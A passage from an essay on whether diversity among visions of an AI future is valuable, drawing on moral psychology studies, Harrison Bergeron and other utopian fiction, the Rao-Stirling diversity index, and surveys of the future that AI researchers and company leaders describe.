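Tomasik (2017) replies that many human values conflict directly, unlike preferences about toppings. Some people consider a world dystopian if it restricts the freedom to do evil, while others think a world is no utopia if anyone can use that freedom. Nature enthusiasts might want to simulate predators killing their prey in graphic detail, and people who care about the simulated animals would want to forbid it. Leaving everyone alone cannot satisfy both sides. Tomasik also doubts that any real compromise would weigh everyone's wishes equally. He expects the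 people with the most power when advanced AI arrives to get most of what they want.

If he is right, some diversity among visions would survive any amount of knowledge and reflection, so ignorance does not explain all of it. People who want a shared vision could not then reach it by argument alone. They would have to use bargaining or force, and the result would no longer be the free agreement that even a liberal pluralist could accept.

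### Disagreement about right and wrong

The disagreement over simulated animals is moral. People may welcome differences in background or taste and still think it bad that others hold mistaken moral views. In *Differentiating diversities*, Haidt, Rosenberg and Hom (2003) tested whether American students make this distinction.

They defined demographic diversity by features that people do not choose and cannot easily change, such as race, gender and national origin. By their definition, a group is morally diverse when a substantial share of its members, perhaps 20 per cent, do not value the goods that the community values most. They compared moral diversity with what the sociologist Émile Durkheim called anomie, a breakdown of shared norms that he linked to higher suicide rates.

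In the first study, the researchers surveyed 32 of the 35 members of a fraternity at the University of Virginia. The students rated their own attitudes on 16 subjects, from athletics to abortion, and said which characteristics would make them more or less likely to admit a new member. They also said how much variety they wanted in the university as a whole, in a small seminar and in a roommate. In the second, the researchers surveyed a broader sample of students outside fraternities. In the third, they varied the moral and demographic features of an imaginary person and measured how much students wanted to interact with that person in more and less intimate settings.

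Moral differences reduced the students' desire to interact more than demographic differences did. The students also valued both kinds of diversity more in a classroom than in other social settings.

The fraternity is a small and unusual sample. Twenty-eight of the 32 students were white, and one of the researchers belonged to the fraternity and recruited the others. But earlier research that Haidt and colleagues review had similar results. In a 1960 study, white participants, including some in the segregated South, said they would rather be friends with a black person who shared their beliefs about God, communism and desegregation than with a white person who did not. Later studies found that race mattered more when the question was about dating. Other research found that work teams with more varied knowledge were more effective, while teams that disagreed about their real task did worse.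 A society with many visions of AI may likewise benefit from varied knowledge but be hampered by disagreement about its goals.

None of this shows that moral diversity is bad, since people can dislike good things, but it suggests some caution about reports that people like diversity. A student may enjoy hearing about ten different futures in a seminar and still not want to live with someone who is working towards the wrong one. People can usually choose a roommate, but everybody has to share the same future, so an opponent's vision of it can feel more personal than an ordinary difference of opinion.

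Haidt and colleagues also argue that wanting moral diversity may be incoherent. Many philosophers hold that moral rules apply to everyone. If someone says she values tolerance but would prefer a world in which many people do not, she seems either to contradict herself or to treat tolerance as a personal taste. This is a stronger objection than the complaint that people who value diversity do not care about truth, because if it is right, wanting everyone to agree is part of holding a moral belief.

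She contradicts herself if, all things considered, she would prefer the intolerant people to stay as they are. But she could want them all to change their minds and still believe that something of minor value would be lost when the last one did. A scientist may be delighted to see a rival's theory refuted and still miss having a rival. The incoherence argument therefore shows only that diversity is not a reason to keep people in serious moral error.

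### Dangers that need joint action

Some dangers would require agreement even if nobody were mistaken about what is good. If one careless group could release a disease or a machine that killed everyone, the other groups' caution would not protect them.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which terrorists can make such a disease. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If survival without the government is worth 100 points, the expected value of the future is 99 without the government and 95 with it. The government would be worth having only if it removed a risk greater than 5 per cent.

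The figures are assumed, and they combine the loss of diversity with the loss of freedom, so they do not show the value of diversity alone. The answer also depends on the danger being temporary. If a 1 per cent risk recurred every century and only a world government could remove it, the chance of surviving without one would fall below 95 per cent after six centuries and keep falling. Over a long enough future, the world government would be the better choice.

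But people can act together without accepting a world government or a shared vision, as two 2026 proposals for slowing AI down illustrate. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments could agree on their ten-year delay without wanting the same world at the end of it. Forethought suggests international limits on the computing power that developers may use, treaties that expire unless governments renew them, and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. Someone who wants AI to create abundance could support all of these measures as a way to get there safely, and so could someone who never wants the most powerful AI built.

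Companies can do the same on a smaller scale. Competitors with quite different hopes for AI could all promise to let outside inspectors examine their work. Because such a promise concerns conduct, a company can keep it without changing its mind about the future. But if nobody can enforce the promise, the company can also break it. A shared vision might then be a better safeguard than a promise, because people who want the same thing have less reason to cheat.

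Agreement on rules is also limited because people who want different futures may sign the same treaty and then disagree about when it should end. A ten-year delay matters far more to someone who expects AI to cure her illness in five years than to someone who never wanted AI. Rules work best when they forbid a few outcomes that almost everyone dreads, which fits Yudkowsky's view that preventing something should take less consensus than steering towards one particular future. The more detailed a rule becomes, the more it depends on what people want instead.

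### Visions that would end the others

Even a rule against human extinction can conceal deep disagreement. Torres (2025) points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth, and that Hilary Greaves and MacAskill have used "human" to include any descendants, even non-biological ones, whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. On such definitions, machines could replace every living person without humanity going extinct. Two people might both promise to prevent extinction while one works towards the replacement that the other wants to stop.

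Visions of replacement also differ in how it happens. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad to cause suffering or cut lives short, including most people who think it would be better if humanity died out. The philosopher David Benatar wants people to stop having children but rejects killing. The Gaia Liberation Front, a radical environmental group, has urged someone to exterminate humanity with engineered diseases. Visions of a future with AI could vary in the same way. People might freely have fewer and fewer children and leave the world to machines they admire, or the machines might kill everyone.

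A vision can also exclude other visions without threatening anybody's life. Tomasik imagines the US military taking control of advanced AI and pressing the rest of the world to adopt American values. He considers this unlikely, but a government that succeeded could permanently rule out other visions.

Adding any of these to a collection of visions increases its variety, and probably its disparity as well. Someone who values diversity in itself might accept the implication and say that every vision counts, so nobody has to judge which visions are good. But they would then have to regard a plan for mass murder as a small improvement to the collection, and they would have a slight reason to invent one if none existed. Baum and Owe doubted that variety is good among kinds of pain, and it is at least as natural to doubt that it is good among wishes for everyone's death.

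Another objection to embracing every vision is that whatever someone wants from the future, someone else can want the opposite, so a person who embraced all values equally would have no reason to prefer one future to another. She could not even prefer a diverse future, since some people want a uniform one. This objection defeats anyone who supports all visions equally, though not someone who is glad that they exist but hopes that only some of them come true.

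A more selective defender of diversity could say that only worthwhile visions add value, so visions of massacre or permanent tyranny add none. This fits the idea that visions matter because they respond to real goods, and it agrees with Raz's requirement that a free life include some good options. But it is hard to decide how good a vision must be to count. If it must be close to the best, and a fussy view of value is correct, almost none of the visions people hold today will qualify. A great many will qualify if the standard is only that most people would not find the imagined world atrocious.

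Someone also has to decide which visions meet the standard, and past societies would have rejected some that most people now admire, including those of the first abolitionists. The peaceful form of replacement is especially hard to judge because its supporters and opponents disagree about whether machines could be worthy successors. Defenders of the standard can reply that a vision may be worthless even if no one has the authority to ban it, so they could let every vision circulate and value only some of them. But a foundation or government that paid for diversity would have to choose which visions to fund, and its choices would reflect its own vision.

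A third possibility is that hostile visions add a little diversity but are nearly always outweighed by the harm they threaten. If a vision would suppress the others, that harm includes a loss of diversity. Suppose people hold ten visions, and an eleventh appears that has a probability *p* of winning and eliminating the rest. The expected number of visions is then 11(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 11 − 10*p*, which is less than ten if *p* is greater than 10 per cent. In that case, even someone who cared only about the number of visions would have a reason to oppose the eleventh.

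The same calculation can go badly wrong when machines replace people. If machines killed everyone and then imagined a thousand futures, the number of visions would go up. Someone who objects cannot appeal to diversity and has to say that the people mattered more. That answer is easy to accept. It also explains why the supposed benefit of another vision is more likely to outweigh the danger when a harmless recluse dreams of a world without people than when a group with the means to bring one about does. The recluse poses almost no danger, so anyone who still sees no good in his vision must think that a vision has to be worthwhile before it counts.

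## What uniform utopias and "Harrison Bergeron" show

People also reject some visions of the future because everybody in them is alike. Stories about uniform societies have probably convinced more readers that diversity matters than any philosopher's thought experiment. But the societies in these stories are usually cruel as well as uniform, so working out how much readers object to the uniformity itself takes some work.

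The standard example is Kurt Vonnegut's *Harrison Bergeron*, a short story set in 2081. Amendments to the US Constitution have made everybody equal "every which way", so nobody may be cleverer, better looking or stronger than anybody else. Agents of the Handicapper General enforce this by making talented people wear handicaps. Dancers on television carry weights and wear masks that hide their faces. George Bergeron, who is far more intelligent than average, has a radio in his ear that blasts a noise every twenty seconds or so to scatter his thoughts. He also has forty-seven pounds of birdshot padlocked around his neck, and faces two years in prison and a $2,000 fine for every ball he removes. His wife Hazel needs no radio because her intelligence is average and she can think only in short bursts.

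Their son Harrison is fourteen years old and seven feet tall. The government has jailed him on suspicion of plotting to overthrow it, but he escapes, still wearing 300 pounds of scrap metal, and breaks into the studio of the programme his parents are watching. He shouts that he is the Emperor and that everybody must obey him at once. He tears off his handicaps, takes a ballerina as his Empress, and tells the musicians that he will make them barons, dukes and earls if they play their best. The couple dance so high that they kiss the thirty-foot ceiling, then hang in the air kissing each other. Glampers comes in, kills them both with a shotgun, and gives the musicians ten seconds to put their handicaps back on.

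The Bergerons' television burns out at that moment. George comes back with a beer and asks Hazel why she has been crying, and she remembers only that it was something sad on television.

### What Vonnegut was attacking

The story first appeared in October 1961, and many critics have read it as an attack on levelling, the attempt to make people equal by holding some back. Literariness' *Analysis of Kurt Vonnegut's Harrison Bergeron* points out that the government in the story doesn't try to raise anyone's abilities and only impedes people whose abilities are above average.

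On a rival reading, Vonnegut was mocking a popular misunderstanding of equality, particularly Americans' Cold War picture of socialism and communism. Socialists were not proposing to handicap talented people, as the government in the story does. Vonnegut sympathized with the left and dedicated a later novel to the socialist Eugene Debs. The story also leaves out money and class, which egalitarians usually care about more than looks. Literariness adds that Harrison stands for an older form of oppression, because he wants to rule.

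An author's politics doesn't determine what a story means, and a socialist can hate enforced mediocrity as much as anyone. The plot is better evidence. Harrison declares himself emperor before he has even taken off his handicaps, so the alternative the story offers to Glampers is a dictator.

In 2005 a lawsuit led Vonnegut to interpret the story himself. Kansas limited the taxes that local districts could raise for their schools, and Tristan Duncan, a lawyer for students in the Shawnee Mission district, argued that this was unconstitutional. Her brief compared the limit to the radios in the story. Vonnegut thought at first that the lawyers might have misread him. In an interview for the Lawrence Journal-World's *Vonnegut*, he explained that he had written about intelligence and talent, and that "wealth is not a demonstration of either one". He thought that if anyone in Kansas was handicapped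 as in the story, it was gifted children with poor parents.

Then Duncan sent him her brief, and he changed his mind about the Kansas law. Education Week quotes a letter of 12 May in which he complained that the reporter had not fully explained the case. He wrote that his story mocks "the idea of legally eliminating envy by outlawing excellence", and that the Kansas legislature meant to do exactly this to its public schools. In both remarks he assumed that it is wrong to hold ability back. The letter favours the levelling reading, but he wrote it 44 years after the story, about a tax dispute, so it is imperfect evidence of what he originally had in mind.

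Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *PGA Tour, Inc. v. Martin* (2001) also echoes the story. Seven of the nine justices sided with Casey Martin, a golfer with a leg disorder who wanted to ride a cart in tournaments where his competitors had to walk. In his closing lines, reprinted in the Federalist Society's *PGA Tour v. Martin*, Scalia compares the ruling to *Animal Farm* and then writes that the year was 2001 and "everybody was finally equal". Robin (2012), in *Justice Scalia*, reads the dissent as a defence of games as a place where people can see how unequal they are.

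Scalia's comparison is loose. A cart gives Martin something he lacks without hindering other golfers, whereas Glampers only hinders people. Scalia also objected to letting athletes play by individual rules, which would make golf more varied. So the most famous user of the story was defending a common standard that reveals talent, rather than diversity.

### Force, lost ability and sameness

At least three things are wrong with Vonnegut's 2081: the government forces people to wear the handicaps, the handicaps take away their abilities, and people end up alike in what they can do. Changing the story gives some idea of how much each matters.

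| Version | What is different | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | Force, lost ability, sameness |
| Volunteers | People put on the weights and radios gladly and may take them off | Lost ability, sameness |
| Compulsory genius | The government makes everyone take a treatment that leaves them all as gifted as Harrison | Force, sameness |
| Assorted handicaps | The government draws lots and takes a different ability from each person | Force, lost ability |
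| Free genius | Everyone decides to take the treatment that makes them as gifted as Harrison | Sameness |

The most telling change to the story is to give people assorted handicaps. One person loses her hearing, another his memory and a third her sense of balance, so people differ more than they did before the government interfered. Hardly anyone would call this version better than the original. It may even be worse, because the handicaps in the original at least had a purpose, which George could explain to his wife.

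The volunteers' choice is sad but familiar, since members of strict religious orders also give up things they could have enjoyed. Forcing people to become geniuses seriously violates their rights, though many of them would be grateful. It is hard to condemn people for becoming geniuses by choice. A reader might miss the comedy of clumsy people, or the pleasure of watching someone do what nobody else can, but few would use force to stop people from making that choice.

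Removing one evil at a time does not measure exactly how bad each is, because some evils may be worse in combination, as Moore's principle about wholes allows, and people may resent force more when its purpose is to make them all the same. Still, if sameness were the main thing wrong with 2081, the fourth version should be much better than the first, and the fifth should be nearly as bad as the first, but neither seems true.

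The original may also be less uniform than it seems. Glampers equalises amounts of ability, which Baum and Owe distinguish from types of people or of life. Vonnegut barely mentions how people in 2081 worship, what they eat or whom they vote for. If anything, their handicaps make them look less alike. Harrison resembles "a walking junkyard", and viewers can pick out the strongest dancer because she carries the heaviest bags. Even the free geniuses could lead different lives, one as a monk and another as a gambler.

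### Levelling down and levelling up

Philosophers have a more exact version of the complaint against Glampers, which Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, then in a population where half the people are blind, blinding the other half would be an improvement in one respect, although it would help nobody. The objection is meant to persuade egalitarians that this is absurd and that equality is therefore not good in itself.

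George's bag of birdshot is the same kind of case. It does nothing for Hazel, unless it spares her some envy. Someone who wants equality for its benefits, such as making people harder to bully, has no reason to want George to carry the bag. The objection applies only to people who value equality apart from any benefit. Some of them, including the philosopher Larry Temkin, accept that blinding everyone would be better in one respect but say it would be monstrous overall.

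Most egalitarians want to level up. Alan Rupe, a lawyer on the opposite side of the Kansas case from Duncan, told the Lawrence Journal-World that his clients did not want "to cut off any mountain tops" but to raise the valleys. Raising the valleys all the way would make the landscape as flat as cutting off the peaks. If uniformity were bad in itself, giving every poor child in Kansas an excellent school would be bad too, and nobody in the case suggested that. People dislike levelling down because of what those at the top lose.

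The objection is also a problem for readers who want to use the story to support diversity. It rests largely on the "person-affecting" view that an outcome cannot be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. This view counts against valuing either equality or diversity in itself, since it implies that a varied set of visions is no better if it helps nobody. *Cultural diversity*, a paper comparing cultures with species, describes the same divide over whether the value of cultures is person-affecting or impersonal, meaning that it need not be good for anyone.

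A defender of diversity could follow Temkin and accept that variety is better in one respect even when it benefits no one, while stressing that it matters little compared with people's lives. But then she cannot also dismiss the egalitarian by asking whom equality would help.

### A machine that removes only a difference

The philosopher Neil Levy offers a purer case than anything in Vonnegut. In a 2002 paper that Baum and Owe discuss, he imagines an "assimilation machine" that painlessly turns members of a disadvantaged minority culture, such as Inuit people or Aboriginal Australians, into members of the dominant one. Everyone enters willingly and comes out as an English-speaking Western liberal. They may well be better off, because they now have the advantages of belonging to the majority, but their old culture is gone.

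Many people, including Baum and Owe, still feel that something bad has happened. This looks like strong evidence for the value of diversity, since the machine seems to remove nothing except a difference.

Levy draws the opposite conclusion. He borrows an argument about endangered species from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Some environmentalists are deeply upset by every extinction, even though losing one species among a great many barely changes the total. Likewise, if there are 5,000 cultures and each counts equally, losing one reduces their number by 0.02 per cent. People feel a far greater loss than that, so the value of diversity cannot explain it, and they must be mourning the culture itself.

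The calculation works best if diversity is measured only by counting cultures. A culture very unlike all the others contributes more to disparity than its share of the count, so losing it could greatly reduce diversity even in a world with many cultures. *Cultural diversity* also warns against fallacies in arguments that rely on the analogy between cultures and species. One difference is that the members of a culture can decide to give it up.

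Adding a second machine, which Levy does not discuss, would test his conclusion. Each time the first machine dissolves a culture, the second founds a new one as unlike the rest as the old one was, so diversity stays the same. If people are no less upset than before, they cared about the particular culture that was lost. If they are a little less upset, diversity was a small part of what they missed. The second reaction seems likely, and it would fit the reply from Baum and Owe, who accept Levy's point but say they never claimed diversity was the only thing of value.

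The word "willingly" is also misleading, because the machine is attractive partly due to the minority's disadvantage. An Inuit parent who enters it to get her children better jobs has accepted a bargain that a fairer society would not have offered her. Some of what looks like regret at lost difference may be anger at that unfairness. To separate the two, we would have to imagine the machine in a country where both cultures were equally rich and respected, and very few people might choose to use it there.

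Visions of the future can have histories, too. A religious community's hope for the world to come may be thousands of years old and bound up with its prayers and holidays, and people could mourn it as they would mourn a language. Other visions are a few paragraphs that someone wrote recently. If people feel the loss because of a vision's history, it makes sense to preserve old visions, but not to invent new ones just to keep the number constant.

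### Why described utopias sound alike

Fictional utopias might also seem uniform only because of how people write about them. Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, argues that utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien, whatever they would be like to live in. They sound dull because a world without conflict leaves little to hope for or overcome, and friendships often grow out of shared trouble. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they could not list, and an invented world is bound to leave some of these out. They sound homogeneous because a concrete description has to include particular habits, which will appeal to only a small part of the population. When readers imagine everybody living that way, the place begins to feel totalitarian.

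Karnofsky's example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community where people work four hours a day and spend the rest on music, chess or tennis. Each detail in a summary of the book sounds like an improvement on ordinary life, but he finds himself picturing false smiles, and someone playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it is all for.

Karnofsky also asked several hundred people to rate descriptions of utopias, some from books and some that he had written. None averaged 4 or higher on a 5-point scale. The highest-rated was a world where people may do whatever they like as long as they do not interfere with others, which he compares to Nozick's framework. This surprised him because most respondents were on the political left. Single features scored much higher than whole worlds. In *Visualizing Utopia*, he reports that "no one goes hungry" and "there is no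 violent conflict" both scored at least 4.5.

Detailed utopias may get low scores mainly because readers differ, even if none of the utopias is flawed. Suppose a description has ten features, each of which appeals to 90 per cent of readers, and that liking one feature has nothing to do with liking another. Then only about 35 per cent of readers will like all ten (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Differences among readers are a good reason not to impose one detailed world on all of them, but this does not imply that the differences are valuable.

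An imagined society can seem uniform because its people really live alike or because the description leaves out their differences. Descriptions of real countries can have the same effect. Someone who hears that the Danes cycle to work and eat rye bread for lunch may imagine millions of identical cyclists. One test is to ask what the author would have to change to add a person who lives quite differently. A Danish motorist who hates bread would contradict nothing in the description. But a woman in *Walden Two* who went about thanking people would be breaking a taboo, and counsellors help members follow the community's code, so some of the sameness there is in the world itself.

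Karnofsky's own attempt at a better utopia starts in a waiting room with four doors, to which anyone may add another. The first door leads to today's world without such evils as disease, hunger and racism. The second leads to a world where everybody lives in constant pleasure. The third leads to one where people compete to make ambitious art, games and scientific discoveries, and still get jealous and quarrel about taste. The fourth is much the same but calmer. People choose a door and whether to be free to leave at any time or to forget the waiting room and return to it after ten years to reconsider.

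Karnofsky finds this arrangement fairly satisfying, although he would not say the same of any of the four worlds behind the doors. The freedom to choose a door explains this more simply than the idea that the set is one of Moore's wholes, made better than its members by their variety. If an official assigned people to doors by lottery, the set would be just as varied but would lose most of its appeal.

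### Uniform and plural worlds in novels

Yevgeny Zamyatin wrote *We* around 1920. Its citizens have numbers instead of names, live behind glass walls and follow a single timetable. The narrator, an engineer named D-503, falls in love with a rebel and begins to have thoughts of his own, which he mistakes for an illness. The state then orders everyone to undergo an operation that destroys the imagination. After his operation, D-503 calmly watches the woman he loved being tortured.

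The society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), a novel usually grouped with "Harrison Bergeron", depends on differences, although Karnofsky stresses how much Huxley emphasizes its homogeneity. The state breeds and conditions five castes, from the Alphas at the top to the Epsilons at the bottom, for different kinds of work. By Stirling's measure, the society has considerable variety and disparity. It feels uniform because people within a caste are much alike and nearly everyone wants the life they already have. The Savage, an outsider who rejects this comfort, demands poetry, danger and the right to be unhappy. Huxley also includes a more plural society, on islands where the government exiles people who have become too individual. One of the world's rulers says the most interesting people on Earth live there.

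Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published from 1987, depict abundance that leaves people free. Artificial Minds far more intelligent than humans run a civilisation with no money and hardly any laws. Its members live for centuries and can change sex or leave whenever they like. Some groups have split off because they disagreed with a war. Karnofsky counts these novels among the most successful utopias, but he notes that most of the action takes place where the Culture meets hostile civilisations. In *The Player of Games*, a champion who is bored at home finds his great contest in a cruel foreign empire. The Culture also interferes with other societies to make them more like itself, so its tolerance of difference has limits.

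Ada Palmer's four-novel series *Terra Ignota* (2016–2021) centres on plurality. By the twenty-fifth century, flying cars let people live on one continent and work on another, and most people belong to "Hives", nations without territory that they choose when they come of age. The Hives have their own laws and disagree about what humanity is for. One of them, the Utopians, is devoted to settling Mars. The peace between the Hives depends on secret killings and a ban on public discussion of religion, and it does not last.

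Plural worlds look much better than uniform ones in this comparison, but in these novels uniformity always comes with a state that operates on people's brains or conditions their children. The Culture is rich and free as well as varied, so we can learn little about variety alone by comparing it with *We*.

William Morris came closer to a fair test in *News from Nowhere* (1890). His future England has no money, government or compulsion, and nearly everyone contentedly does handicrafts or works the land. An old man grumbles that life was livelier under competition, and nobody stops him. Some readers love the place, while others would soon be restless there. Their complaint has some merit, but it is much milder than the one they would make about Glampers.

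Novelists also choose whose point of view readers share. In a uniform society, a character who does not fit in gives the writer a ready-made plot, and readers naturally take that character's side. A contented citizen of 2081 would give a novelist little conflict to write about.

### From worlds to visions

Even if fiction proved that a world with many ways of life is better than a uniform one, that would be a conclusion about diversity within a vision, which does not depend on how many visions people have. A four-member reading group could combine diversity within visions and diversity among them in any of these ways.

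| | The worlds they hope for are uniform | The worlds they hope for are plural |
|---|---|---|
| **The members share one vision** | All four hope for the single timetable of *We* | All four hope for Karnofsky's waiting room and its doors |
| **The members have different visions** | One hopes for *We*, one for *Walden Two*, one for Thomas More's *Utopia* and one for endless identical bliss | One hopes for the Culture, one for Palmer's Hives, one for Nozick's framework and one for the waiting room |

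Each vision at the bottom left would make the world monotonous, just as tiling the universe with one good pattern would. Thomas More's *Utopia*, for instance, describes 54 cities so alike that anyone who knows one knows them all.

The lesson of fiction can even work against diversity among visions. A reader who finishes *We* and *Brave New World* determined never to hope for a uniform society has ruled out a whole class of visions. If everyone did the same, nobody would hold a uniform vision. The remaining visions might also be more alike than the ones people gave up. The Culture, the Hives, Nozick's framework and the waiting room all let people choose how to live and change their minds, while Skinner's and Zamyatin's societies have much less in common. Someone who valued disparity among visions as an end would have to be a little sorry if the uniform utopias lost their last admirers, provided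 those admirers were harmless.

Fiction gives stronger support to a different claim, about people's ability to imagine a future at all. The state in *We* already controls how its citizens live when it decides to remove their imaginations, and readers tend to find this the most frightening thing it does. The radio in Vonnegut's story has a similar effect. While watching the ballerinas, George starts to wonder whether dancers should have to wear handicaps, and a noise from the radio ends the thought. He has no chance to imagine a different society, and the only alternative he can describe to Hazel is the old one, in which everybody competed with everybody else.

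Suppose Glampers abolished the weights and masks and kept only a quieter radio, which interrupted people when they began to picture a different society. They could be as brilliant and varied as they liked in every other way. Most readers would still object, but unlike in the original story, they would be objecting to interference with people's visions of society.

But they would be objecting to the interruption of people's thinking, which would be an outrage even if everyone would have come to want the same future without it.

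## How diverse the visions of AI now in circulation are

Even without a device like George Bergeron's radio, people could end up imagining much the same future if a few visions of AI received nearly all the attention. Finding out whether this has happened requires some counting. The example of the hundred magazine articles showed how to judge variety, balance and disparity separately, but combining them into a single number makes it easier to compare two collections of visions, or the same collection in two different years.

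### One number for three properties

The Rao-Stirling index does this. It takes its name from the statistician C. R. Rao and from Andy Stirling, whose definition of diversity Baum and Owe borrowed. Stirling (2007), in *A general framework for analysing diversity in science, technology and society*, treats variety, balance and disparity as necessary for diversity, but none of them as enough alone. To calculate the index, one takes every pair of visions, multiplies the distance between them by the share of each, and adds up the results:

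*D* = Σ *d*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ, over all pairs of visions *i* and *j*.

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of attention that vision *i* gets, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between visions *i* and *j*, from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible).

Let A be abundance run by benevolent machines, B a catastrophe at the hands of hostile ones, and C slow and ordinary technical change. Out of every ten articles, eight describe A, one describes B and one describes C. Someone who cares about what each vision assumes AI to be might put A and B only 0.2 apart, since both treat it as something like a separate species, and put C 0.9 away from either. The index is then

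(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.016 + 0.072 + 0.009 = 0.097.

If a reader picks an article at random, puts it back and picks again, the average distance between the visions in the two articles is twice this figure, or about 0.19.

The table shows what happens when the shares change. For comparison, it also gives the "effective number" of visions, exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ), which is the number of equally common visions that would have the same Shannon entropy. This measure does not account for the distance between visions.

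| Case | Shares | Rao-Stirling index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A 0.8, B 0.1, C 0.1 | 0.097 | 1.9 |
| A splits into near-twins 0.05 apart | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.105 | 3.3 |
| Equal shares | A, B and C one third each | 0.222 | 3.0 |
| C has half | A 0.25, B 0.25, C 0.5 | 0.238 | 2.8 |

If half the articles about abundance described doctors curing cancer first and the other half described them curing dementia first, the effective number of visions would rise from 1.9 to 3.3, but the index would hardly change. Spreading attention evenly over the original three visions would more than double the index.

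The last row shows that the index can rise while balance falls. The index is higher when C has half the articles than when all three have equal shares, because C is far from the others. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, says that the index doesn't solve the problem of combining variety and balance. He proposes scoring each of the three components separately between 0 and 1, using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, for balance. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* also finds no unified method for measuring diversity. Separate scores are probably more useful for visions, since a shortage of ideas is a different problem from a shortage of attention for existing ideas.

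### Who sets the distances

Measuring each vision's share requires deciding whether to count articles, readers or money. If one article in ten is about ordinary change, it might still have more readers than the other nine together. Measuring how much the visions differ from one another is harder, because counting is not enough. Someone has to judge which differences matter and how much, and Stirling designed his framework so that people who disagree about this could each apply it from their own point of view.

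How diverse these visions seem depends on which features are compared. An engineer choosing between two Californian AI companies may think their hopes for the future are very different, while a farmer in Lesotho may think both promise the same thing, and neither is mistaken. A critic who wants to show that the debate is narrow will tend to pick features that the leading visions share, while a company that wants to look distinctive will pick features that set it apart.

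Using software to measure the distances makes this choice harder to see but doesn't remove it, because somebody has trained the software to treat certain texts as similar. It is safer to report the index under several sets of distances and check whether the conclusion holds. Researchers who study visions of AI mostly compare texts or interviews, so they rarely state their distances, and readers have to work out which differences each researcher considered important.

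### What AI researchers hope for

*AI for Just Work* (Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh, 2025) describes the prevailing vision among AI researchers as "largely a monoculture", centred on replacing human workers and raising productivity. According to the paper, supporters of this vision believe that AI will become able to solve very hard problems, including the ones it causes, that machines will free people from toil by replacing them, and that higher productivity will make everyone prosperous. They attribute most harms to mistakes and malicious users. The paper finds that visions based on justice, democracy or sustainability exist, but only in small niches such as "AI for social good".

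The position paper by Jin and colleagues draws its evidence from other people's research. One study identified performance, generalisation, efficiency and novelty as values expressed in 100 highly cited machine-learning papers. Jin and colleagues also point to a survey of 2,778 AI researchers about the future of AI, and to the widespread fear of losing one's job to a machine.

The evidence is weaker than the word "monoculture" suggests. A paper about a faster algorithm reveals little about the world its authors would like to live in. Someone who fears that a machine will take her job is predicting a future, and presumably hopes for a different one. Jin and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept that individual researchers imagine many different futures, but argue that peer review, funding and promotion favour some of these over others. If so, many visions exist but get very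 unequal support. Citation counts are reasonable evidence for that claim, since they record what the field rewards.

Even the goal that critics attribute to the whole field is several different goals. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, examined definitions of AGI and human-level AI and found that they rest on incompatible values. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and his co-author proposed testing whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested asking it to enter an average American home and make coffee. Other researchers want the definition to reflect what people value besides money, but to exclude physical tasks such as Wozniak's.

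Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn critics of AGI against assuming that its supporters all want the same thing. But they also find the range of questions about human-level AI "limited", and a definition of AGI contains much less than a vision of the future. A test of whether a machine can multiply money and a test of whether it can make coffee may suggest different futures, but neither describes how people would live in them.

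Interviews come closer to people's actual hopes. Hautala and Heino (2023), in *Spectrum of AI futures imaginaries by AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore*, asked 35 people who worked on AI and robotics to describe their best, worst and most likely futures. The answers fell along three scales:

- from a meaningful life alongside AI to machines that control and destroy humans
- from inventing things with AI in a democratic society to growing inequality and fear of dependence on technology
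- from a sustainable economy with dispersed power to an economy of efficiency that corporations control

On average, the interviewees expected a future near the good end of the first scale, in the middle of the second and near the bad end of the third, so they were more worried about corporate power than about killer robots. Hopes for a sustainable economy and dispersed power are also among the values that Jin and colleagues find missing from the mainstream.

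The sample was small, included only six women and left out the biggest technology companies. The interviews took place in 2018 and 2019, and the interviewees did not foresee how quickly AI would advance, so their answers are now mostly of historical interest. The method may also have hidden some diversity. Researchers who sort 35 conversations into three scales look for what people have in common, so they could easily leave out a hope that only one person mentioned.

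### What company leaders promise

Heads of AI companies reach far more people than most researchers do. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk typically describe success in similar terms: cured diseases, solved energy problems, better education, less work and greater prosperity. The paper presents this as a personal observation, without a count of speeches or essays.

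It is plausible that current visions of AI are much alike, but this depends on how closely one compares them. Almost everybody wants to cure cancer, including people who would rather not have talking machines, so a list of such goals will make any group of people look alike. Differences appear when someone asks who will govern afterwards, or what people will do all day. The essay criticizes the leaders' shared hopes for leaving such questions unanswered. It also argues that AI is unlikely to cure cancer and leave the rest of life as it was, because somebody would develop the technology further.

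The same essay collects visions well beyond this list. The philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to remove the biological causes of suffering. Some people hope that humans and machines will gradually merge. Others would build powerful tools but no autonomous agents, so that people keep making the decisions. Another proposal would reserve Earth and its surroundings for ordinary human values such as family and parties, and leave the distant galaxies to people with more ambitious aims. These visions differ widely. They probably get only a tiny fraction of the public attention that a chief executive's essay does, though nobody quoted here has measured it.

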